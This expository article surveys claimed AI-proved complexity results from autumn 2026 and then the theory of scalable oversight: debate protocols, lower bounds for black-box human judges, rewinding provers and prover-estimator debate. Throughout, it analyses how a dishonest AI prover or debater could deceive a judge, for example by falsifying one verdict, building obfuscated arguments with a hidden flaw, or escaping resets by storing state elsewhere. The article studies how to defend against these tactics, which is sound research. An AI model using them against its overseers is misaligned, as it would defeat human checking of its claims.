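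### How a faster algorithm gives a lower bound

The refutation of ETH is a positive result about algorithms, but it also implies that some functions need large circuits. Williams developed the general method, which turns a fast satisfiability or counting algorithm into a circuit lower bound. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, set out the argument for the new algorithms, and it can be told with a prover and a judge:

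1. By a hierarchy theorem for proof checking, there is a problem whose yes answers have proofs that a judge can check in 2ⁿ steps, but no proofs of any form that a judge can check in 2^(*n*/2) steps.
2. Each question of this problem translates into an enormous 3-SAT formula, which is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. The formula has exponentially many variables, but a circuit with a fixed multiple of *n* gates can list the variables in any given bracket.
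3. Suppose that a circuit with *s* gates could compute every bit of the formula's first satisfying setting. The prover could then send this circuit instead of the whole setting. The judge connects three copies of it to the circuit from step 2, one for each variable in a bracket. The result is a circuit that outputs 1 for exactly those brackets that the setting makes false.
4. The new algorithm counts these brackets in about 2^(A*s*/√log *s*) steps, for some constant A. If *s* = η*n*√log *n*, that is about 2^(Aη*n*), which is less than 2^(*n*/2) when the constant η is small enough. If the count is zero, the judge accepts. This contradicts step 1, so the circuit must have more gates.

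OpenAI's paper concludes that, for infinitely many lengths *m*, some function of *m* bits needs at least a constant times *m*√log *m* two-input gates. Wu and Wang extend this to "and" and "or" gates with any number of inputs, though their lower bound is smaller by a factor of log log *m*. The argument avoids relativization because the counting algorithm has to read every gate, which it cannot do inside an oracle. It avoids natural proofs because step 1 uses diagonalization.

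However, no AI could compute the function in this theorem for long inputs. The known way to find the first satisfying setting takes exponential time, even with an oracle that answers NP questions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* reported in November 2026 that nobody had yet proved a superlinear bound for functions in NP, meaning a bound that exceeds every fixed multiple of *n*.

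### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic published its proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports.

The conjecture is about the determinant and the permanent, two functions with almost identical formulas. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an *n* × *n* matrix, both functions use every product of *n* entries with one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. If the rows stand for *n* workers and the columns for *n* jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

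Determinants are easy to compute because most of the work cancels out. For the permanent, the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough. (In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent equals the determinant, and the proof needs a different polynomial.)

Aaronson compares the two lower bounds. Anthropic's is 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) for some constant *c* > 0, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since 2^(log *n*) = *n*, we can write them as

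*n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)) and *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/4)).

The exponents in both bounds grow without limit, so the bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but the exponents grow very slowly. If *c* were 1, Anthropic's bound would reach *n*³ when *n* is 2²⁷, about 134 million, and *n*¹⁰ only when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound is still a large improvement, since for more than forty years nobody had proved a better bound for the permanent than about *n*² log *n*.

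Both proofs compress a supposed small circuit and then finish with diagonalization. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a theory that Strassen developed for matrix multiplication to divide the problem into two cases. An argument about matrix rank settles one case, and diagonalization settles the other. Aaronson thinks diagonalization allows the proofs to avoid the natural proofs obstacle, because they do not depend on a property that random functions share. He could not yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization.

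Theorists are also unsure how much of an obstacle natural proofs are in algebra. *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (Kumar, Ramya and colleagues, 2020) gives conditional evidence that they are an obstacle. An equation for VNP is a polynomial that is zero on the coefficients of every polynomial in VNP, so it serves as the efficient test in a natural proof. The paper shows that such equations are hard to compute if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size. The bounds from November are too small to prove that it does.

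According to Computational Complexity, the closest statement to VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits, which work with bits, is that polynomially many gates in about (log *n*)² layers cannot compute every function in #P. This is weaker than the claim that NP problems need superpolynomial circuits, but VP ≠ VNP does not imply it. Algebraic circuits may be easier to analyse. For instance, a judge can test an algebraic circuit in VP on random numbers to tell whether it always outputs zero, while the same question for a circuit with only two layers of "and" and "or" gates is as hard as satisfiability.

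### Matrix multiplication and distinct words

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest number ω such that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω additions and multiplications. OpenAI published an algorithm with exponent 9/4 on 6 October, and on 24 November it published a proof that no algorithm does better. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants, the school method takes about 10¹² multiplications, the new algorithm takes about 10⁹ steps, and reading the entries takes about 10⁸.

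Many researchers had expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the lower bound surprised him more than the value, because he had never thought that proving ω > 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. On the same day, OpenAI also showed that the Fourier transform of N numbers takes about N√log N linear operations, again with matching upper and lower bounds.

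The matrix paper also contained the result about element distinctness that changed the record on which the DQC threshold is based. This result is the first superlinear lower bound on general Boolean circuits for an explicit function, and the function is in P. OpenAI had not pointed it out. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found it while reading the paper.

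OpenAI's Lean proof was about tensor networks, in which each node combines small tables of numbers from its neighbours. *Go Check Yourself* proved in Lean that a Boolean circuit with *s* gates and *n* inputs can be converted into a network with at most *n* + 3*s* + 2 nodes. A circuit with too few gates would therefore give a network smaller than OpenAI's proof allows, so the proof also gives a lower bound on circuit size.

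A better proof cannot give a much stronger lower bound for this function, because a circuit can solve the problem with about *n* log *n* gates by sorting the words and comparing neighbours. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits requires a superpolynomial lower bound for some function in NP. According to Faisal, Zamir illustrated the effect on the chance of such a breakthrough as a rise from 1% to perhaps 5%, and stressed that it remains unlikely.

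### What fell and what stands

Each of the main results has a neighbour that is still open:

| Settled in autumn 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT does not need 2^(cn) steps for any fixed c > 0 | Does it need more than polynomial time (P ≠ NP)? |
| The permanent needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | Can a program that also works with bits compute it in polynomial time? |
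| Element distinctness needs more than any fixed multiple of n gates | Does any function in NP need more than polynomially many gates? |

Other results from the autumn do not separate the classes either. AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that approximate solutions to certain puzzles are as hard to find as exact solutions to NP problems. But both are easy to find if P = NP. The complexity theorist Yupan Liu proved, with the help of AI, that a single prover can justify any answer in PSPACE to a quantum judge by exchanging only two messages. This is another guarantee, and it leaves open whether the judge could have found the answer alone.

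In November AI also proved Aaronson and Ambainis's 2009 conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that it limits the advantage quantum computers have when they query a black box with random contents. For yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer needs at most polynomially more queries than a quantum computer on most inputs. The result is a lower bound on queries, which are much easier to count than steps of computation.

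P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. NP ≠ coNP must also be unproved, because it would imply P ≠ NP. P ≠ PSPACE could be proved without settling P versus NP, but nobody has announced a proof.

Experts disagree about how long this will last. In the same post, Fortnow writes that he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks too many of the necessary ideas are missing, and he compares applying language models to the problem to asking a crowd of cavemen to reach the moon. A reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be equally confident that people could not solve the problem in centuries. The reader also recalled Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. Proving it could once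 have seemed hopeless, because a proof has to rule out every possible denser arrangement, but mathematicians eventually did so.

Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". His confidence that P ≠ NP has changed much less. It fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and rose to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

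## Failures that can be proved when human judgment is a black box

If researchers model human judgment as an oracle, they do not have to settle P versus NP to prove that oversight fails. An oracle is a black box, so the judge can learn about it only by querying it, and the proof only has to count those queries. Such a proof still separates two complexity classes, but only for machines that can query the oracle, and theorists have known how to prove separations of this kind since the 1970s.

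### The verdict that nobody checks

Suppose a company has a million contract clauses and a lawyer can say whether each one is acceptable. A prover reports the parity of the lawyer's verdicts, meaning whether the number of acceptable clauses is odd or even. This is an artificial but simple example of a result that depends on every verdict, since changing any one verdict changes the parity.

A dishonest prover can list all million verdicts and falsify just one. If the judge asks the lawyer about 1,000 clauses chosen at random, the chance of finding the lie is 0.1%. The judge has to ask about 666,667 clauses to find it with probability 2/3.

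Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover protocol can avoid this problem. (ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which all parties can query the same table of random answers.) Here is a simplified version of their argument for *t* verdicts. Suppose an honest prover convinces the judge with probability at least 2/3, a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 1/3, and the judge asks the lawyer about at most *q* clauses.

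1. Take any list of verdicts with even parity. The honest prover claims "even", and the judge accepts with probability at least 2/3.
2. Choose a clause at random and reverse the lawyer's verdict on it. The parity is now odd.
3. A dishonest prover can still claim "even". It runs the honest prover's program, but whenever the program looks up the reversed verdict, it supplies the old one. It therefore sends exactly the messages that the honest prover sent in step 1.
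4. The judge can notice a difference only by asking about the reversed clause. Since we chose it at random, the probability of this is at most *q*/*t*.
5. The judge therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − *q*/*t*. This must be at most 1/3, so *q* is at least *t*/3.

For a million verdicts, the judge has to ask about at least 333,334 of them. The inequality in the paper is looser and gives about 86,000, which is still a fixed fraction of the total. These bounds hold even if the judge tosses coins, questions the prover for many rounds and reads an argument that contains all million verdicts. They also hold if the dishonest prover has limited computing power, which is the usual assumption in cryptography, because the lie in step 3 takes hardly more work than the truth.

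Barbara and colleagues also proved a limit on how short the prover's messages can be, even if the judge may ask far more questions. Suppose each 100-bit key has its own 100 questions, and the prover claims that the oracle answers no to all 100 for at least one key. If the prover may send 50 bits and the judge may ask a million questions, a judge who uses no randomness can ask about at most about 2⁵⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁷⁰ keys across all possible messages, or one key in a billion. For nearly every key, no message leads the judge to ask any of its questions, so the judge cannot tell whether that key works.

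### What earlier oracle failures were worth

Guan and colleagues trace impossibility results of this type to a 1988 paper by Fortnow and Sipser, who described an oracle for which a single prover cannot convince a judge of every true coNP statement. One such statement is that the oracle answers no to every 100-bit string. A judge who can ask about only a tiny share of these strings will almost certainly miss a single yes.

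This failure does not carry over to problems without an oracle. The theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, gives single-prover protocols for all of PSPACE, which includes coNP. In 1994, Chang and colleagues showed that the failure does not require a specially designed oracle. With a random oracle, some PSPACE problems have no single-prover protocol, with probability 1. This refuted the random oracle hypothesis, which held that two complexity classes are equal exactly when they are equal for almost all random oracles.

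### Why a second debater helps

In a debate, Bob can look up the verdicts too. If Alice falsely claims that the parity of a million verdicts is even, Bob can repeatedly narrow the dispute to half of the remaining list, as in the debate about primes, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single clause. The judge asks the lawyer only about that clause. Step 4 of the impossibility proof fails because Bob directs the judge to the one verdict the judge needs to check.

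This works for any oracle because the debate theorem relativizes. But Bob must be honest and know, or be able to predict, up to a million verdicts.

The single-prover protocol behind IP = PSPACE needs no Bob, but it has to test polynomials at numbers for which a lawyer has no verdict to give. If the oracle does have answers there, the impossibility disappears. Chen and colleagues consider an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial, and their judge needs only one query:

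1. The prover commits to two polynomials. G gives the *i*-th question when its input is *i*, and F gives the *i*-th answer.
2. The prover shows, using a cryptographic protocol, that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks a random number *u*, gets G(*u*) and F(*u*) from the prover, and asks the oracle whether F(*u*) is the right answer to G(*u*).

If even one answer is false, F differs from the polynomial of true answers at almost every point. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, the two polynomials agree at no more than 10⁸ points. If there are 2¹²⁸ numbers to choose from, the judge misses the lie with a probability of about 3 in 10³¹, unless the prover breaks the cryptography.

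Any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, so the method could apply to an AI that searches the web. But someone trustworthy must evaluate the polynomial at the random point, and its value there generally depends on every entry in the database.

### Results that survive a few wrong verdicts

The parity of a million verdicts is an extreme case. Suppose the company instead wants to know whether most of its clauses are acceptable, and 600,000 are. The answer stays the same unless about 100,000 verdicts change. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Here ε is about 10%, while for parity it is zero.

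A prover who gives a false result for a robust computation has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, so random checks can catch it. The judge must first stop the prover from changing its answers in response to the checks. In the cryptographic version of the protocol, the prover sends a short fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers, then proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle. The probability that every check misses a false answer is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 1/e², or about 13.5%. If ε is 10%, the judge asks 20 questions, and asking 100 instead reduces the probability to about 0.003%.

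Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment is error-prone, so a result that depends on a few verdicts does not mean much. This is reasonable for a survey of opinion, but much less convincing for their main example, a long contract in which every passage must be correct. If all the passages are correct, changing a single verdict changes the result, so the computation is not robust.

They suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. For a contract, this does not reduce the number of questions. Suppose five lawyers judge each of 1,000 clauses, giving 5,000 verdicts. Changing three verdicts on one clause can change the result, so only two changes are always harmless, and ε is 2/5,000. The judge then has to ask 2/ε = 5,000 questions. However many lawyers the company adds, 2/ε stays above 4,000, while asking one lawyer about every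 clause takes only 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated form of redundancy could do better.

Their protocols also require the judge to have a description of the computation, so they do not cover tasks that people want an AI to do but cannot specify step by step.

### Resetting the AI between questions

A developer who runs the prover on its own computers can save the prover's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to replace the fingerprint. The judge asks for the 17th answer on the prover's list, restores the prover to its state before that question, and asks for the 50,003rd. The prover does not know about the first request, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The judge gets the same information as it would from a list the prover wrote down in advance.

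For robust computations, the judge needs about 1/ε oracle queries, and the guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues also applied rewinding to an existing cryptographic proof system for computations without an oracle, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

Rewinding does not get around the impossibility theorem. The liar in the parity example answers from a single fixed list with one false verdict, so resetting it reveals no contradiction. The method also fails if the AI can store information where the reset does not reach, such as a file on another machine. This could be hard to rule out for an agent with internet access.

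Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues had used the same images for a debate experiment, in which two debaters revealed a few pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. In Guan and colleagues' test, the oracle is a small neural network that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a given digit. It identifies the right digit from six random pixels only 59.4% of the time, but the computation takes a majority vote over 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets of six pixels.

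On a typical image, about 30% of the votes could change without affecting the result. The judge therefore needed a median of only 74 to 80 queries at every size tested, from 256 votes to 67 million, with a chance of less than one in a trillion of accepting a false result. At the largest size, that is 840,000 times fewer queries than counting all the votes. The judge ran faster than a direct count only above about seven million votes, but a direct count is unusually fast here because the program looks up the network's answers in a table. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count.

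The test shows that the protocol is fast enough to run. It is weaker evidence that real oversight tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which at least an eighth of the votes could change harmlessly. The prover was a program written to follow the protocol, not an AI model that might lie or resist being reset.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Robustness treats all verdicts alike, though some usually matter more than others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Alice supports a claim with a list of subclaims and says which of them are true. We give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the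 subclaims.

For example, Alice might claim that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 papers on it support its use. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the majority to disappear. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. The table compares this with other ways of combining 99 papers:

| How the papers decide the claim | Changes that can overturn it | Harmless fraction ε | Sensitivity ρ |
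|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 99 in favour | 50 | 49% | 2 |
| Majority, 66 in favour | 17 | 16% | 3.9 |
| Majority, 50 in favour | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| All must be in favour, and are | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| One particular paper decides | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the advantage of sensitivity over robustness. If a claim depends entirely on one paper, it is not robust at all, but it is easy to check because everyone knows which paper to examine. An ε-robust computation, however, always has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε.

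In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses at once if her argument has a sensitivity above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, reversing the subclaims she got wrong would overturn it. Those subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend the chosen subclaim in the same way, and after *d* levels a person judges what is left.

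One such debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 final questions, but if ρ is 4, the probability is at least 1/64 for one debate and at least 99% for 293 debates. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the claim, not know which subclaim is false. Alice, however, must be able to answer every subclaim correctly and find an argument that is not too sensitive. She cannot argue that a contract is safe because each of its 1,000 clauses is safe, since that argument has a sensitivity of 1,000, compared with 1 for the claim that a particular clause makes the contract unsafe.

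Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with black-box judgments. If every step of a *d*-level argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge must together make at least ρᵈ/3 queries to decide correctly with probability 2/3. The proof again works by changing verdicts that Bob and the judge are unlikely to query. For the parity of a million verdicts, ρ is a million and *d* is 1, so the minimum is again 333,334 queries.

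This is consistent with the debate in which the judge asks about only one clause, because Li and colleagues count Bob's queries as well as the judge's, and Bob may have to look up every verdict in that debate. Their theorem limits how much a debate can reduce the combined work of Bob and the judge, even if a person does very little of that work. It also applies only to one fixed way of splitting up the claim, with different questions at the end of every branch, so a better argument for the same claim could still take less work to check.

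### Must a useful proof relativize?

AISI holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety. A relativizing theorem holds for every oracle, so it holds for human judgment, however that judgment works. Guan and colleagues add that such a theorem also covers the capabilities of future AI systems, which nobody knows yet. If AISI is right, IP = PSPACE has no direct use for human judges.

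AISI's researchers call this a heuristic. They apply it only when the judge is a human or something similarly opaque, and they accept that someone may find an application where it fails.

One reply to the impossibility proof is that human judgment may follow regular patterns even if we can't see how it works. The proof needs a second lawyer who agrees with the first on 999,999 clauses and disagrees on one, and it treats both lawyers as equally possible. A real lawyer who accepts a clause will usually accept another with almost the same wording. A false verdict might therefore conflict with the verdicts on similar clauses, and a judge who knows the lawyer's habits could notice this without asking the lawyer. The low-degree oracle is an extreme case of such regularity. Chen and colleagues suggest studying oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but nobody has yet shown that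 human judgment has enough structure for a protocol to exploit. Knowing the lawyer's habits also helps least with unusual clauses, which may be the ones that cause trouble.

Another reply is to replace the lawyer with a trained model. A neural network is a circuit whose gates are all known, so techniques that fail for oracles can be applied to it. Chen and colleagues use one such protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in which the judge's running time grows mainly with the circuit's depth instead of its size. A prover could use it to show what the model's verdicts on a million clauses add up to, without the judge consulting the lawyer. But the judge still needs to know whether the model agrees with the lawyer. Random checks can show that it usually does, which is enough for a robust result but not for parity.

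Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE will ever apply to people, because someone would have to read the code of human judgment. But they conclude from their lower bound that debate protocols can improve further only if researchers relax the black-box assumption in some other way.

Relativization also does not protect against a judge who is wrong. AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such errors as a weak point of debate. A theorem that holds for every oracle also holds when the oracle is a lawyer who always overlooks the same kind of loophole. It then guarantees the result that follows from the lawyer's mistaken verdicts.

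## Obfuscated arguments, a failure observed but not proved

Debate can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake, because an honest debater may be unable to find the opponent's lie. The debate theorem rules this out by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In experiments with people, however, debaters who knew that an argument was wrong often could not locate the error. Such obfuscated arguments are the best-known objection to debate, but a proof that they defeat debate in general would run into the same barriers as proofs of the other failures.

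### Honest debaters with a time limit

In the debate about primes, an honest Alice must know how many primes lie in each half of the range, and no known algorithm can count them quickly when the numbers are large. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge and the honest debater must both work efficiently, while a dishonest debater may have unlimited time.

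Suppose that a program answers a question in T steps, some of which consult human judgment with a query of *l* bits. There is then a debate that the honest side always wins, with these costs up to constant factors:

| Party | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | T log T steps |
| Judge | *l* log T steps |
| Human judgment | a fixed number of queries, however large T is |

The debate is a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out the program's whole run. Bob can find the first wrong step by running the program himself. If T is a million, T log T is only about 20 million.

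The theorem for uncertain judgments is weaker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which leaves out studies with clear flaws. Alice might say that three quarters of people would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. But many small errors in such estimates can add up. The theorem therefore assumes that if every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final yes changes by less than K points. The judge then needs about K² queries, which reduces the judge's work only if K is well below √T.

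Even a fixed number of queries can be large. With the constants in the paper's protocol and K = 1, a single disputed step requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, samples of human judgment. Better constants may well be possible.

A more basic limitation is that T counts the steps in an argument that people could check, and that argument may be far longer than the AI's own route to the answer. For software, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI that can quickly recognise a safe program would still have to write all of this down.

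Recursive debate, such as the debate about primes, avoids writing out the whole argument because Alice splits only the subclaim that Bob picks. If every claim splits in two, ten rounds lead to one of 1,024 possible final claims, without anyone writing out all of them. But Bob has to pick the right subclaim each time.

### The physics debates

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems, for example about icebergs, a circular train track or a ball on a string. They recruited judges online and accepted only those who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument but not solve the problems themselves.

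Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. They made debaters state explicit claims and objections to counter evasive answers. They also let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which countered ambiguous statements. But they found no rule that stopped long arguments with one hidden mistake. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they studied.

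The honest arguments were long too. In two published examples, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from debates among a small group of people, and it doesn't include a count of how often obfuscation worked. No one had systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

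### A thousand steps, one of them false

Barnes and Christiano also describe a recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone knows, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Bob knows that F is false, but he can't say which claim is wrong without knowing whether A is true.

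Alice can defend each of the two claims similarly. For a claim X, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. So each time she splits the single false claim, one of the two new claims is false.

After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 final claims, and exactly one is false. Bob can only say that each is 99.9% likely to be true. If the judge checks claims at random, they need 973 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

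The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind. Suppose an honest Alice defends a true claim with 1,024 correct steps, and a dishonest Bob replies that one of them must be wrong but he does not know which. The judge hears the same two positions as before. A judge who trusts Alice in such cases will also accept obfuscated arguments for false claims, and one who trusts Bob will reject long honest arguments. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

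### What a proof of failure would need

Turning this into a theorem would first require proving that Bob cannot find the flaw. If he has time to check all 1,024 steps, he can find it, so the argument must have far more steps, or steps that are hard to check.

Factoring provides an example of steps that are hard to check. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Exactly one range does, since only the smaller of the two primes is below the square root. Fast tests show that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that Alice is lying. But he can reliably name the range that contains the factor only if he can factor the number, because Alice could split each range he names into 1,000 parts,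 and about 100 rounds of this would give him the factor.

The assumption that factoring is hard is unproved, and some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose an argument has 2ⁿ steps, a known program produces any step on request, and another program checks a step in polynomial time. "Is there a false step in the first half?" is then an NP question, because a false step is itself proof that the answer is yes. If P = NP, Bob can answer such questions in polynomial time and find the flaw by asking *n* of them. A proof that he cannot find it would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

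One would also have to prove that no other protocol exposes the lie, but in the factoring example, another does. By a theorem of Fermat, dividing 2 to the power *x* − 1 by *x* leaves a remainder of 1 if *x* is a prime number above 2. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can quickly do similar tests on 617-digit numbers, so Bob can ignore Alice's 1,000 ranges and present such a test to the judge. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to cause a problem in a real debate.

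The proof would also have to cover designs still unpublished in 2020, such as the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, which have no opponent who has to find a flaw.

Both parts of the proof are possible if the debaters' knowledge is a black box. The proof adapts the counting proofs of the previous section. Suppose the debaters have a reliable intuition, which the judge cannot consult, about whether an argument of N steps is sound. Suppose also that anyone can examine single steps.

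1. In one case, all N steps are correct. Alice honestly says so, and Bob falsely reports an intuition that there is a mistake.
2. In the other case, one random step is false. Bob honestly reports his intuition, and Alice pretends that all the steps are correct.
3. The dishonest debater in each case can imitate the honest one in the other. The judge then sees the same debate in both cases, unless Bob or the judge examines the false step.
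4. If they examine at most *m* steps, the probability of this is at most *m*/N. To be right with probability 2/3 in both cases, they need *m* to be at least N/3.

For 1,024 steps, that is 342 checks, whatever the rules of the debate. But the proof assumes that Bob has no other way to support his intuition, whereas in the factoring example he has Fermat's theorem. The physics debates were probably somewhere in between. An expert may distrust an argument because similar ones have led to messy calculations before, which is a real reason but hard to convey to a layperson.

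Barnes and Christiano conclude that efficient debaters can justify only answers in MA (NP with a judge who may toss coins), not everything in PSPACE. They offer this as an analogy rather than a theorem. Nobody has proved that MA is smaller than PSPACE, and a proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE.

### Making Alice find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) introduced a new protocol in which the honest Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities instead of searching for the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show where his probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice now gains almost nothing.

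The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a yes is. A random draw with Bob's probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A random draw with that probability decides whether it counts as true, and he may take the earlier draws into account.
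4. The judge works out whether the claim is true if the subclaims are as drawn, and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The stakes rise with every round. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last claim, and Alice is paid according to the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability.

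Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the first is false with probability 1/4. If it is drawn as true, he gives 1/3 for the second, then 1/2 for the third, and finally 1 for the fourth. Once one is drawn as false, he calls the rest true. The draws therefore always produce exactly one false subclaim, which is consistent with his statement that the whole claim is false. Alice cannot gain from challenging his estimates, because she does not know which are too high and which are too low. With 1,000 subclaims, she will almost certainly pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1%. After another split into 1,000, it is off by about one in a million.

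### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If she gives 1,000 correct subclaims that must all be true, he can say that exactly one is false. His error on each subclaim is only 0.1%, but he is completely wrong about the claim. Alice can win only if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim.

The paper first expressed this as (ε, ρ)-stability. Let *p* be the correct probabilities of the subclaims and *p*′ any others. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if

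|*pᵢ* − *p*′*ᵢ*| < ε for every subclaim *i* implies |P(claim) − P′(claim)| < ρε,

where P and P′ are the probabilities of the claim that result from *p* and *p*′. The theorem required ρ = ½. For example, suppose Alice has three true subclaims and needs only two of them. If Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are false is 2.8%, which is below the allowed 5%. If she needs all three, the chance that her argument fails is 27%.

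In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that their main theorem was wrong because of this definition. The definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim for every possible outcome of the earlier ones, so his errors could not all coincide. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability of each subclaim. Bob can then give each of the three possible pairs of subclaims a 5% chance of being false together. Each subclaim is still false with probability 10%, but the probability that two are false is now 15%. An argument is ρ-stable if the error about the claim is never more than ρ times the largest error about a subclaim. In this example ρ is 1.5, the same as the fractional block sensitivity in the previous section.

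### The theorem and its price

The corrected theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice there is a Bob, of limited size, who keeps her average reward to at most *c*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where *c* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is as small as one likes.

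So Alice earns the most by answering correctly. She answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrong, or fewer than one in 20 for ε = 1%, if η is ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, and training brings both debaters close enough to their best strategies.

Bob's circuit has at most a constant times *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η² gates, each of which may run Alice's program. The exponential factor arises because Bob handles all 2^*q* combinations of answers to the subclaims. If Alice cites 99 papers in a single step, *q* · 2^(3*q*) alone exceeds 10⁹¹, so she has to split claims into a few parts at a time.

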